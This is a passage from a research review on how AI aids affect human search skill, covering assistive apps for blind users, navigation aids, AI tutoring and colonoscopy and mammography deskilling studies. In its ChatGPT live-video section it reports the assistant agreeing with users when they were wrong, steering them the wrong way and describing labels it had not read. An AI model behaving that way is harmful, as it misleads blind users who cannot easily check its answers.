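Sridhar and colleagues conclude that NaviSense supports independence. Their participants preferred it, rating it 4.6 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for Be My AI and 1.9 for the glasses, and praised the sounds and vibrations. But the researchers measured speed, errors and preferences, and didn't ask participants how independent or in control they felt. An app that steers the hand may help people retrieve a box without a sighted helper while giving them less control over how they search for it.

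### Asking an assistant that can be wrong

General-purpose AI assistants can now answer spoken questions about live video. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested the live video version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in December 2024. Six blind people and two with low vision used it for tasks such as telling products apart and finding things in unfamiliar buildings. Two researchers accompanied them and stepped in when necessary. Assistants have changed a lot since then, so the faults described here may be less common in current ones.

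ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and contained the answer. A participant with low vision held up three chocolate bars, asked which had the most cocoa, and got the right answer. It also told a blind man how to tilt a package to reduce the glare on its label. It did much worse when people were moving, because it answered questions but didn't alert them when what they were looking for came into view. According to an online summary of the study by Chang and colleagues, one participant looking for an umbrella had to ask 18 times whether it was visible.

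With that arrangement, only the user decides when to get help, yet they have less control than with a system that interrupts. A blind person can't know when the umbrella has come into view, so they have to keep asking or risk walking past it. The students who could request a detector's marks had a milder version of this problem.

Participants tried to shape ChatGPT's answers to their needs. It sometimes asked them to check something by looking, or suggested that they find a sighted person. They explained that they were blind, but its later answers didn't consistently take this into account. The ability to give instructions therefore gives people only limited control if those instructions don't reliably change what the assistant does.

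ChatGPT's mistakes were also hard to recognise. Some answers came from general knowledge instead of the picture. In the summary's example, ChatGPT described the usual ingredients of a jar of oregano without reading the label. Such an answer may well be true, which makes it harder to notice that the assistant hasn't read anything. ChatGPT also tended to agree with users when they were wrong, and encouraged them to keep going while directing them the wrong way.

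This tendency to agree undermines the easiest check a blind person has, which is to ask again. If a woman asks "Is this the paprika?" and the assistant tends to say yes, she learns little from the answer. "What does this label say?" is a better question because it doesn't suggest an answer. Even then, a second reply from the same assistant isn't independent evidence, and neither is a second mark from the same detector.

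### How blind people can check

In the NavSight study, Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind and low-vision people struggled to verify the output of camera-based AI and blamed themselves for its failures. The self-blame is understandable, because a wrong answer could come from the software, a badly aimed camera or a thumb over the lens, and someone who can't see the picture has no direct way of telling which. People who blame themselves may try harder with an app they ought to stop using for that task.

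A person using an app that analyses photographs can take another picture and compare the answers. This works fairly well for errors caused by glare or a poor angle, because a new picture may avoid them. It helps little when two things look alike, such as penne and rotini, because the software may make the same mistake every time. Wu and colleagues point out that people can't recheck live video in the same way, because an error may last only a moment.

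Better checks use a different source. The woman with the jar can open it and smell the contents. She can try a second app, though it may be built on a similar model. She can also call a sighted person through a service such as Be My Eyes or Aira. Be My Eyes volunteers may not always be available, and Chang and colleagues say Aira costs about $65 a month. With either service, she would have to show a stranger her kitchen, which she may prefer to avoid.

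The terms in the earlier rule for when to check, p × d × V > C, can differ between a blind person and a radiologist. A radiologist's check takes a few seconds (C) and has a fairly high chance of revealing the problem (d), whereas a blind person's check might require a phone call and some loss of privacy. If there is no way to check, d is zero, and accepting the answer isn't over-reliance in the earlier sense, because the person has skipped no check worth making. They can still decline to act on the answer. Telling them to be more careful would achieve very little, but giving them an easier or more private way to check would help.

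### Choosing to delegate

So far, doing more of the search oneself has mostly counted as having more agency, but someone who is blind or has low vision might reasonably disagree. A sighted person who asks a friend to fetch the keys is still in control, because they have chosen not to spend their time looking. Similarly, a blind man who tells a device to find the keys and wants no part in the search is exercising agency over his time and energy, which he may care about more than the search. Insisting that he take part for his own good would override his decision.

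Users' comments give some support for this. NavSight's participants liked being able to choose the marks but found the constant adjustment burdensome, and one said that too many choices might make the app less useful. VeasyGuide's users welcomed having less to search for. But the people with spinal cord injuries described earlier were on average more satisfied when they steered a robotic arm themselves. Preferences differ between people, and the same person may want to choose their own fruit at a market but not want to search for a dropped sock.

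A good reply is that delegating is only a real choice if the person can find out how it is going. Someone who sends a friend for the keys knows roughly how reliable the friend is and can check what the friend brings back. A blind person who follows an assistant's directions away from the exit has also delegated, but on false information, and can't take back control without some sign that something is wrong. So the objection to full delegation is weaker for a dropped sock, which the person can identify by touch, than for a bottle of pills or a road crossing.

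Users can stay involved in a search without sharing in every step. *Human–AI Co-Navigation for Indoor Object Search under Uncertainty* proposes that the system search by itself and the user offer occasional guidance when the search becomes uncertain or inefficient. In computer simulations, with a program playing the user, guidance helped most when it corrected the system's wrong guess about where the object was likely to be. But a blind person in an unfamiliar building may not know that the guess is wrong, and so may be unable to correct it.

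Developers could make checking easier by having the system show when it is uncertain. Wu and colleagues suggest that NavSight display uncertain marks differently from confident ones, and a talking assistant could say that it can't read a label instead of guessing. This depends on the system's confidence matching its accuracy, and people may fail to use the information well, as McCarley's volunteers did.

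Users can also test a system themselves, much as airports test screeners with fictitious weapons. A blind person could ask about ten tins whose contents they already know, including a few with similar labels, and ask for something that isn't on the shelf. This doesn't require sight, and it gives a rough idea of whether the assistant is reliable enough for that cupboard. An assistant with a fairly high error rate could still get all ten right, so passing this test would be a poor reason to trust it with medicines.

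## Learning experiments: what people can do once help is removed

Suppose a screener's detector breaks down after a year, and the screener finds fewer knives than they did before they had it. They may have lost some skill, or they may still have the skill but have got used to searching less carefully. A colleague who trained with the detector might do just as badly because they never acquired the skill. The first screener would need practice if they have lost skill, or a reason to try harder if they haven't, while the colleague would need different training.

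*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a clear example of skill loss from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila. Accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they no longer had it. The next section discusses a less clear case, in which colonoscopists found fewer adenomas without AI after they had begun using it.

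### A design that could tell them apart

Researchers could test everyone unaided, give a random half of them a detector for a few months, test everyone unaided as soon as it is gone, and test them again later. These invented figures show the share of knives that people might find in each unaided test:

| Group | Before | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no detector | 80% | 80% | 80% |
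| Experienced, lost skill | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Experienced, less effort | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Trainees, no detector | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Trainees, never acquired the skill | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trainees with a detector get no worse, so the harm is visible only when they are compared with other trainees. Separating lost skill from reduced effort is more difficult. Retesting people after a month of unaided work may not be enough, because a habit of searching less could last longer than that, and a lost skill could return within the month. Researchers could also record how long people search, or pay them for each knife they find in one of the tests. If payment immediately brings the results back to 80%, people still had the skill.

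Most of the experiments below have no delayed test, so they can't show whether a loss lasts.

### Searching with arrows, a radar or a compass

*The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall* (Kumaran, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied both searching and memory. The 24 participants wore a HoloLens 2 headset and looked for 24 virtual gems on a university concourse of about 1,450 square metres, which also contained real and virtual furniture. Each person searched once unaided, once with an arrow above every gem, once with a radar display and once with a compass bar, with the gems in different places each time. They had ten minutes for each search and had to walk up to every gem to classify it. While searching, they also listened to a stream of words and responded to one of them.

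People missed at least one gem in 14 of the 24 unaided searches, compared with three searches with the radar, two with the arrows and one with the compass. All three aids shortened the search. The arrows were the fastest aid for the first six gems but had no reliable advantage over unaided search for the last six, perhaps partly because columns and corners hid some of them. People also responded more slowly to the spoken word when using the compass than when searching unaided.

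After all four searches, participants went through a list of objects and said whether each had been real, virtual, both or absent. They were least accurate about the real objects. Kumaran and colleagues think the aids partly explain this. The eye tracking gives some support, because people looked outside the display area less often with the radar or compass than without an aid. But everyone had used every aid before the memory test, so the test can't show whether any aid harmed memory. It shows only that people hunting for virtual gems remembered virtual objects better than real ones. Testing memory after the first search would have allowed a comparison between people who had used an aid and people who hadn't.

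### Letting the walker choose the landmarks

Research on satellite navigation has come closer to the design above. *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* (Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant, 2019) varied how much the navigation system did. In the study, 64 people followed an 800-metre route through an unfamiliar part of Zurich using a map on a tablet, then had to walk back the same way without it. They knew there would be a second task, but not what it was.

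For half of the participants, the tablet vibrated near three landmarks and displayed a description of each. The others chose three places themselves and typed in their own descriptions. The tablet also showed participants their position, either all the time or only for ten seconds when they pressed a button.

| Who chose the landmarks | Position on the map | People who took a wrong turn on the way back |
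|---|---|---|
| The walker | On request | 3 of 16 |
| The walker | Always shown | 3 of 16 |
| The system | On request | 10 of 16 |
| The system | Always shown | 6 of 16 |

In total, 6 of the 32 people who chose their own landmarks went wrong, compared with 16 of the 32 whose landmarks the system chose. This difference did not show on the way out, when nobody took a wrong turn and the groups took about the same time, even though the people who typed descriptions had to stop to do so.

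Brügger and colleagues suggest that choosing landmarks may have helped people learn the route and that the vibrations may have distracted them from it. A group with no landmarks would have shown how much each contributed. The instruction to record places relevant to the route may also have prompted people to memorise it.

Making people press a button to see their position didn't help. Among people whose landmarks the system chose, more went wrong when they had to press the button than when their position was always visible, though with 16 people in each group this could be chance. They pressed it a median of 14 times, compared with three times among people who chose landmarks themselves. Pressing a button involves people to some extent, but it directs their attention to the tablet, whereas describing a landmark requires them to look at the street. A search tool meant to keep people involved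 should probably ask them about the scene.

### A sound that gives only the direction

*Rethinking GPS navigation* (Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues, 2021) compared spoken turn-by-turn directions with a sound that seemed to come from the destination. The sound was a continuous clip-clop played through headphones, with a high "ting" added when the person faced roughly the right way. People guided by the sound had to choose their own paths.

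The 53 participants searched for five places on Microsoft's campus. Before and after, they pointed a phone towards each place from the start, and afterwards they also pointed from a new spot and marked the places on a blank map. For people who had worked there at least six months, the two methods gave similar pointing results. The 24 newcomers, who had been there less than three weeks, differed more:

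| Newcomers' average error | Spoken directions | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start, before | 51° | 52° |
| Pointing from the start, after | 37° | 17° |
| Pointing from a new spot, after | 51° | 34° |
| Marking places on a map, after | 178 m | 86 m |

People walked about the same distance with either method. The groups were small, and the newcomers' improvement didn't differ reliably between the methods, although their error afterwards when pointing from the starting location did.

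Clemenson and colleagues attribute the better learning to the more active role that the sound gave people. But the sound also continuously indicated the straight-line direction of each place, which people needed to know for the pointing test. Spoken directions such as "turn left" did not include this information. The newcomers may have learned more because they received more useful information, regardless of how many decisions they made.

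People who choose their own path with an aid may still learn less than they would unaided. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes an experiment by Gardony and colleagues in which an aid gave only the direction and distance of the target and still impaired memory, apparently by dividing attention. This is compatible with the result from Clemenson's team, which had no unaided group. A sound may be better for learning than spoken directions but worse than no aid.

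These experiments measure memory for one place, which matters a good deal to a blind person at home. A device that steers her hand to the paprika every evening may leave her no better at finding it alone, while one that says "top shelf, two o'clock" might teach her where it is. Soundscape, the app in the campus experiment, was built for people with impaired sight, but all 53 participants were sighted. The results are much less relevant to a screener, whose targets can be anywhere, and nobody in these experiments had to recognise a hidden target.

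### Learning to read images with AI

Medical training is closer to that kind of skill, and AI sometimes seems to help there. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes two experiments with medical students. In one, by Cheng and colleagues, students who trained with AI became better at identifying hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In the other, by Dao and colleagues, students who learned to interpret chest X-rays with AI did no better than a control group. The students learning about fractures had 100 training cases, while the others had 15. The chest software was also less accurate, since it had to identify many kinds of abnormality.

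*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a randomised comparison of 12 radiology residents learning to rate breast ultrasound images on the BI-RADS scale. After training, the average score was 38 for residents who had studied alone, 52 for those who had used computer-aided software and 54 for those who had an expert teacher. With so few residents, the similar scores for software and teacher are weak evidence that the two are equally good. The evidence that both are better than studying alone is more convincing, and feedback is a likely reason for the difference. A student who examines an image, commits to an answer and then sees the software's answer gets a correction that ordinary practice may not provide. A detector would therefore be useful for teaching when its marks appear after the person's own search, which is also the arrangement that reduced misses in Kunar's experiments.

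Better performance with AI can easily be mistaken for learning. The review of medical education credits AI with educational potential because trainees reached the right diagnosis on 55% of brain scans with it and 30% without it. This is a large benefit, but it shows only what trainees can do while using the AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes the same objection to data on how people use AI at work, which record tasks and outputs but not whether users get better at doing the tasks alone. Fan proposes linking these records to independent tests and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

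Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied the effects of AI during residents' training. Eight radiology residents rated how badly COVID-19 had affected different regions of the lungs in 150 chest X-rays. They worked without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the process. The study usefully compares ways to offer help, and better ratings with AI could be a first sign that residents are learning from it. To confirm that, the same residents would have to improve on new images without AI. Even then, they would have learned to grade visible damage, which is a different skill from finding a small lump that they might never look at.

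### Giving up sooner

The best evidence about reduced effort comes from arithmetic and reading, not search. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a random half of participants had an AI assistant, GPT-5, that already had the solution to every problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

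| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: AI removed / never had AI | Skipped: AI removed / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading, experiment 3 | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, so more weak solvers remained in their group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took beforehand without help. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

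In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This is weak evidence that hints are harmless, because the groups probably differed from the start in ways that three easy problems couldn't reveal. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% of people who never had one, and an assistant they didn't use is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions. Better evidence for hints comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu, Christian and colleagues also describe. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it later, but the harm was smaller with a version designed to guide them.

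Persistence matters in search because, in Wolfe's model, experience shifts the threshold at which people stop looking. If months of using a detector lower that threshold, a screener could recognise knives as well as before but miss more of them when the detector is off. In Moher and colleagues' study, volunteers helped by a reliable red circle stopped searching sooner, even on displays without one, but the study did not test them after the circles were removed.

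The effect may also be smaller at work. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they could skip questions without losing money, whereas a screener can't skip a bag. Participants were also tested immediately after suddenly losing the assistant, so some of the skipping may have come from annoyance that would soon pass. Liu, Christian and colleagues didn't test them again later, but they cite an experiment by Barcaui that found lasting harm after students used AI for coursework, so such effects may not all be temporary.

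### Skipping the practice

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a clearer case of people failing to acquire a skill. Its 52 participants were software engineers, most of them junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, one of its libraries. All of them wrote two pieces of code with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could produce the code on request. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

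The biggest difference was on questions about finding faults in code. Engineers without the assistant had run into more errors while working, and Anthropic suggests that fixing those errors taught them how to find others. Scores also varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. Because the engineers chose their own approach and the groups were so small, these results can't show that the approach caused the difference.

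This explanation doesn't fully apply to search. Faulty code usually fails, so the programmer finds out, but a screener who misses a knife in an ordinary bag gets no sign of the mistake. Unaided practice may therefore teach a screener less than it teaches a programmer, and a trainee screener may lose less by going without it. Planting targets and telling screeners whether they found them would make unaided practice more like programming in this respect.

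An experiment with logic puzzles had three of the four parts of the ideal design. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people unaided, randomly assigned them to 20 minutes with no help, help with a small points penalty or help with a larger one, and then tested them unaided again. Participants had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point.

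Unaided speed tended to improve with practice in every group. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, though the difference between cheap help and none was too uncertain to rely on. In the final test the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help. People with cheap help still learned, though perhaps more slowly, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

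People who worked longer on their own before asking for help also improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for that time. This again favours showing marks after the person has searched, but it is only a correlation, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

Wu, Belem and colleagues also cite a chess study in which the effects of AI depended on whether it prescribed moves or directed the player's attention. In an X-ray search, a mark that only directs attention may give most of the answer, because a screener who knows where the knife is has very little left to do. A chess player who knows which part of the board matters still has to find the move.

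### Waiting for help

Some assistants offer help without being asked. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tested one with 32 people who were answering general-knowledge questions. It used mouse movements and changes in the skin's electrical activity to predict when someone was struggling, then offered an explanation from a language model. Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. The system failed to offer help in 23% of the cases where people needed it, compared with 51% under a control condition.

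This addresses a weakness of help on request, since earlier survey research found that often fewer than 10% of people used optional explanations. It would only partly solve the problem in search, because someone who has overlooked a knife may show no sign of difficulty.

Such a system could also teach people to wait for help. If help arrives whenever they hesitate, hesitating becomes the easiest way to get an answer, and they put off the effort that would have given them practice. Researchers couldn't detect this from accuracy while the system is running, because waiting for a good explanation improves accuracy. They would have to record whether people do less for themselves before each offer of help as the session goes on, and then test how well people do when no help is offered.

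A man with low vision who uses an object finder might stop scanning the shelf and hold his phone still until it speaks. If the finder responded to how much of the shelf he had scanned instead of how long he had paused, he would have a reason to keep looking.

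## Records and trials from clinics: detection with the AI and without it

The learning experiments were short, and most participants were new to the task. Clinics have experienced doctors who have used a detector on real patients for months. Colonoscopy is the most informative case because many hospitals already record each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth). Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get fewer bowel cancers later.

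### Colonoscopy with the AI running

Doctors in randomised trials find more adenomas with AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a review of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. In COLO-DETECT, a randomised trial of 2,032 patients in 12 English hospitals, the rates were 56.6% with AI and 48.4% without it (Seager, Sharp and colleagues, 2024, *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*). Medtronic, which distributes the software, funded the trial. The doctors knew when the AI was on, so they may not have searched equally hard in both groups.

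Results from routine practice are weaker. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of non-randomised studies in which AI didn't improve detection. At Stanford, Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients during a three-month trial of the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. *Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection* (Gotkine, 2022) reports that 30 doctors at a large Israeli centre had a lower detection rate in the six months after it introduced AI than in the six months before.

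Detection improves more with AI in some groups than in others. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of patients with AI and 27.2% without it, although only 33 of their patients had AI. Among experienced doctors in that study, the differences in adenoma detection could have been due to chance. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that a randomised trial at expert centres found no significant gain in patients with an inherited risk of bowel cancer.

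COLO-DETECT took place in ordinary hospitals, so the setting alone doesn't explain why trials and routine records disagree. One possible reason is that the software is sure to be on during a trial, and doctors who know someone is comparing their results may pay more attention to the software. Before-and-after records also compare different patients, who may have had more or fewer adenomas to find.

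Finding more adenomas may not prevent many more cancers, because most of the extra ones are small. In the 22 trials that reported advanced growths, doctors found them in 12.7% of patients when using AI and 11.5% when not. Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on using AI, because the evidence on cancers and deaths was too uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* identifies ACCEPT, a large trial that is still running, as a study that could answer the question.

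### How MASAI divided the reading

Breast screening has stronger evidence on cancers diagnosed later. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whose last screening found nothing. Some of these cancers are new, and others were visible on the earlier images.

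Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI met that standard, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. Radiologists found 80.5% of the cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that 29% more cancers were detected with AI.

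The AI changed who read each image as well as what they saw. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The software gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
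3. The radiologists always saw the score. They read the images first without marks and then with them, but the software supplied marks only for scores from 8 to 10, or about 30% of examinations.
4. The software flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists were to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the first 80,000 women, this took 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 for a similar number of women in the other group.

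Reading the images before seeing the marks worked best in Kunar's experiments. But a radiologist who can see a score of 2 already knows that the software rated cancer as unlikely. Earlier studies of the same software, cited by Lång and colleagues, found that 87 to 90% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. At the trial's rate of about six cancers per thousand women, roughly one in every 1,200 examinations with lower scores would contain a detectable cancer. A single reader, a very rare target and a reassuring score make complacency more likely, but the trial didn't measure how carefully radiologists read the low-scoring images.

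MASAI tested the score, the marks and the order of reading together, so better detection at high scores could have offset some loss at low ones. Overall detection matters more to the women screened than how it varied by score, but it would help designers of such systems to know which of the three produced the gain.

Before each session in the trial, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the same people read with AI in some sessions and without it in others. If using AI had made them less careful when it was off, they would have read the comparison group's images less well, and the AI would have looked better than it was. The published results can't rule this out because they compare the two groups with each other, not with the radiologists' work before the trial.

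Other screening programmes have tested giving more of the work to the AI. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on 31,301 women whose mammograms were assessed both with and without AI. In the AI procedure, software cleared the low-risk mammograms without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per thousand women and the share called back from 4.8% to 5.5%, while the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of past examinations in which a similar arrangement would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

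Radiologists can't become complacent about images they never see, but they also lose practice at reading ordinary healthy images. These studies didn't test how well the radiologists read without the AI afterwards.

### Three studies of doctors working without AI

Three colonoscopy studies have measured detection without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a fall in Poland. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no fall in Japan. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in Norway.

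| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before AI, 648 after it arrived | 2,356 over three years | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
| Were the doctors still using AI on other patients? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
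| Result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

#### Poland

Four Polish clinics introduced polyp software in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in about three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. Melina Kunar, who led the mammogram experiments described earlier, is a co-author.

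Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding one (the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of finding none) were 0.69 times their earlier level (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance.

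The fall was uneven. The 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, while the five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%. Those five account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell more at clinics that started high. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results that were partly due to luck are followed by more ordinary ones. However, regression to the mean should also raise rates at clinics that started low, and rates fell at all four clinics.

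Doctors still found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, and they found six cancers before and eight after. If they started to miss more, they probably missed mainly small growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that their detection rate could have risen or fallen by nearly half without the data showing it.

A commentary quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. That goes too far if deskilling means a lasting loss of skill. Nobody tested these doctors again after they stopped using AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it.

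#### Japan

Okumura and colleagues followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers excluded about 70% of patients, then paired similar patients from the two kinds of room, leaving 4,712.

The researchers tracked the doctors with cumulative summation, a running total that moves up or down after each patient depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. When the total is plotted, a lasting change in performance appears as a bend in the line. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved over the three years, even in the rooms without AI. The other doctors showed no significant change in those rooms, and neither group declined.

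The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this result reassuring but notes that developers of the AI took part in the study. It also contrasts the result with the one from Poland, and says the fall there was greatest among less experienced doctors. That is a mistake, because every doctor in the Polish study was experienced.

The reassurance is also limited because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, such as practice or more attention to their detection rates. Nobody in the study worked entirely without AI, so it couldn't show whether the doctors would have improved more without it.

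In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that, in the same data, the doctors had found more of the most serious growths in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura confirms that the percentages were 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% and 0.7% for invasive cancers. But the number of high-grade adenomas was almost the same, at 79 without AI and 72 with it, in two groups of 2,356 patients. The percentages don't fit those group sizes and are probably shares of all the growths found. If so, finding more small adenomas with AI would lower the share that were serious, even if doctors found just as many serious ones.

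The difference in cancers found, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. Okumura notes that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so a doctor would be unlikely to overlook them with or without AI. Okumura thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways that the matching did not account for. That seems the more likely explanation, but the laboratory evidence that marks can make people miss unexpected objects is a reason to test it in a randomised trial.

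#### Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and the team analysed 5,013 in all. Because of the third phase, this study comes closest to testing what people can do once help is gone.

The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined, found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before AI and 39.5% with it. The researchers had expected this gain to last, but it didn't. The rate in the third phase was 36.3%, still higher than before AI, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few of the colonoscopies by then. After adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the odds of finding these polyps were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).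 This figure doesn't account for changes in the patients, who were older in the third phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, so there were probably more polyps to find.

The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. It was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. The odds ratio for the third phase compared with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six doctors did better after the AI than before it, and three did worse. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, which shows how much one doctor's rate can vary for reasons unrelated to AI.

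The inexperienced doctors' flat result isn't entirely reassuring, because they joined the third phase an average of about 17 months after joining the first, and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. As in the invented example in the previous section, AI could have slowed their learning, and the study had no comparison group of trainees who never used it. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to gain. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

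By contrast, another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work. It compared only six doctors, so differences in ability or teaching could easily have produced this result.

### Changes in the patients and the workload

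The fall in detection at the Polish clinics is unlikely to be pure chance, but something other than AI may have caused it. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, a figure that excludes the first 100 at each clinic.

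People from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the proportion of men rose from 38% to 45%. Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But the adjustment grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou considers differences between the patients a major concern. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation and other trends over time could explain the fall in adenoma detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London gives a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*.

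Doctors who see many more patients may also spend less time on each one. They search while withdrawing the camera, so withdrawal time would be a good indication of this, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

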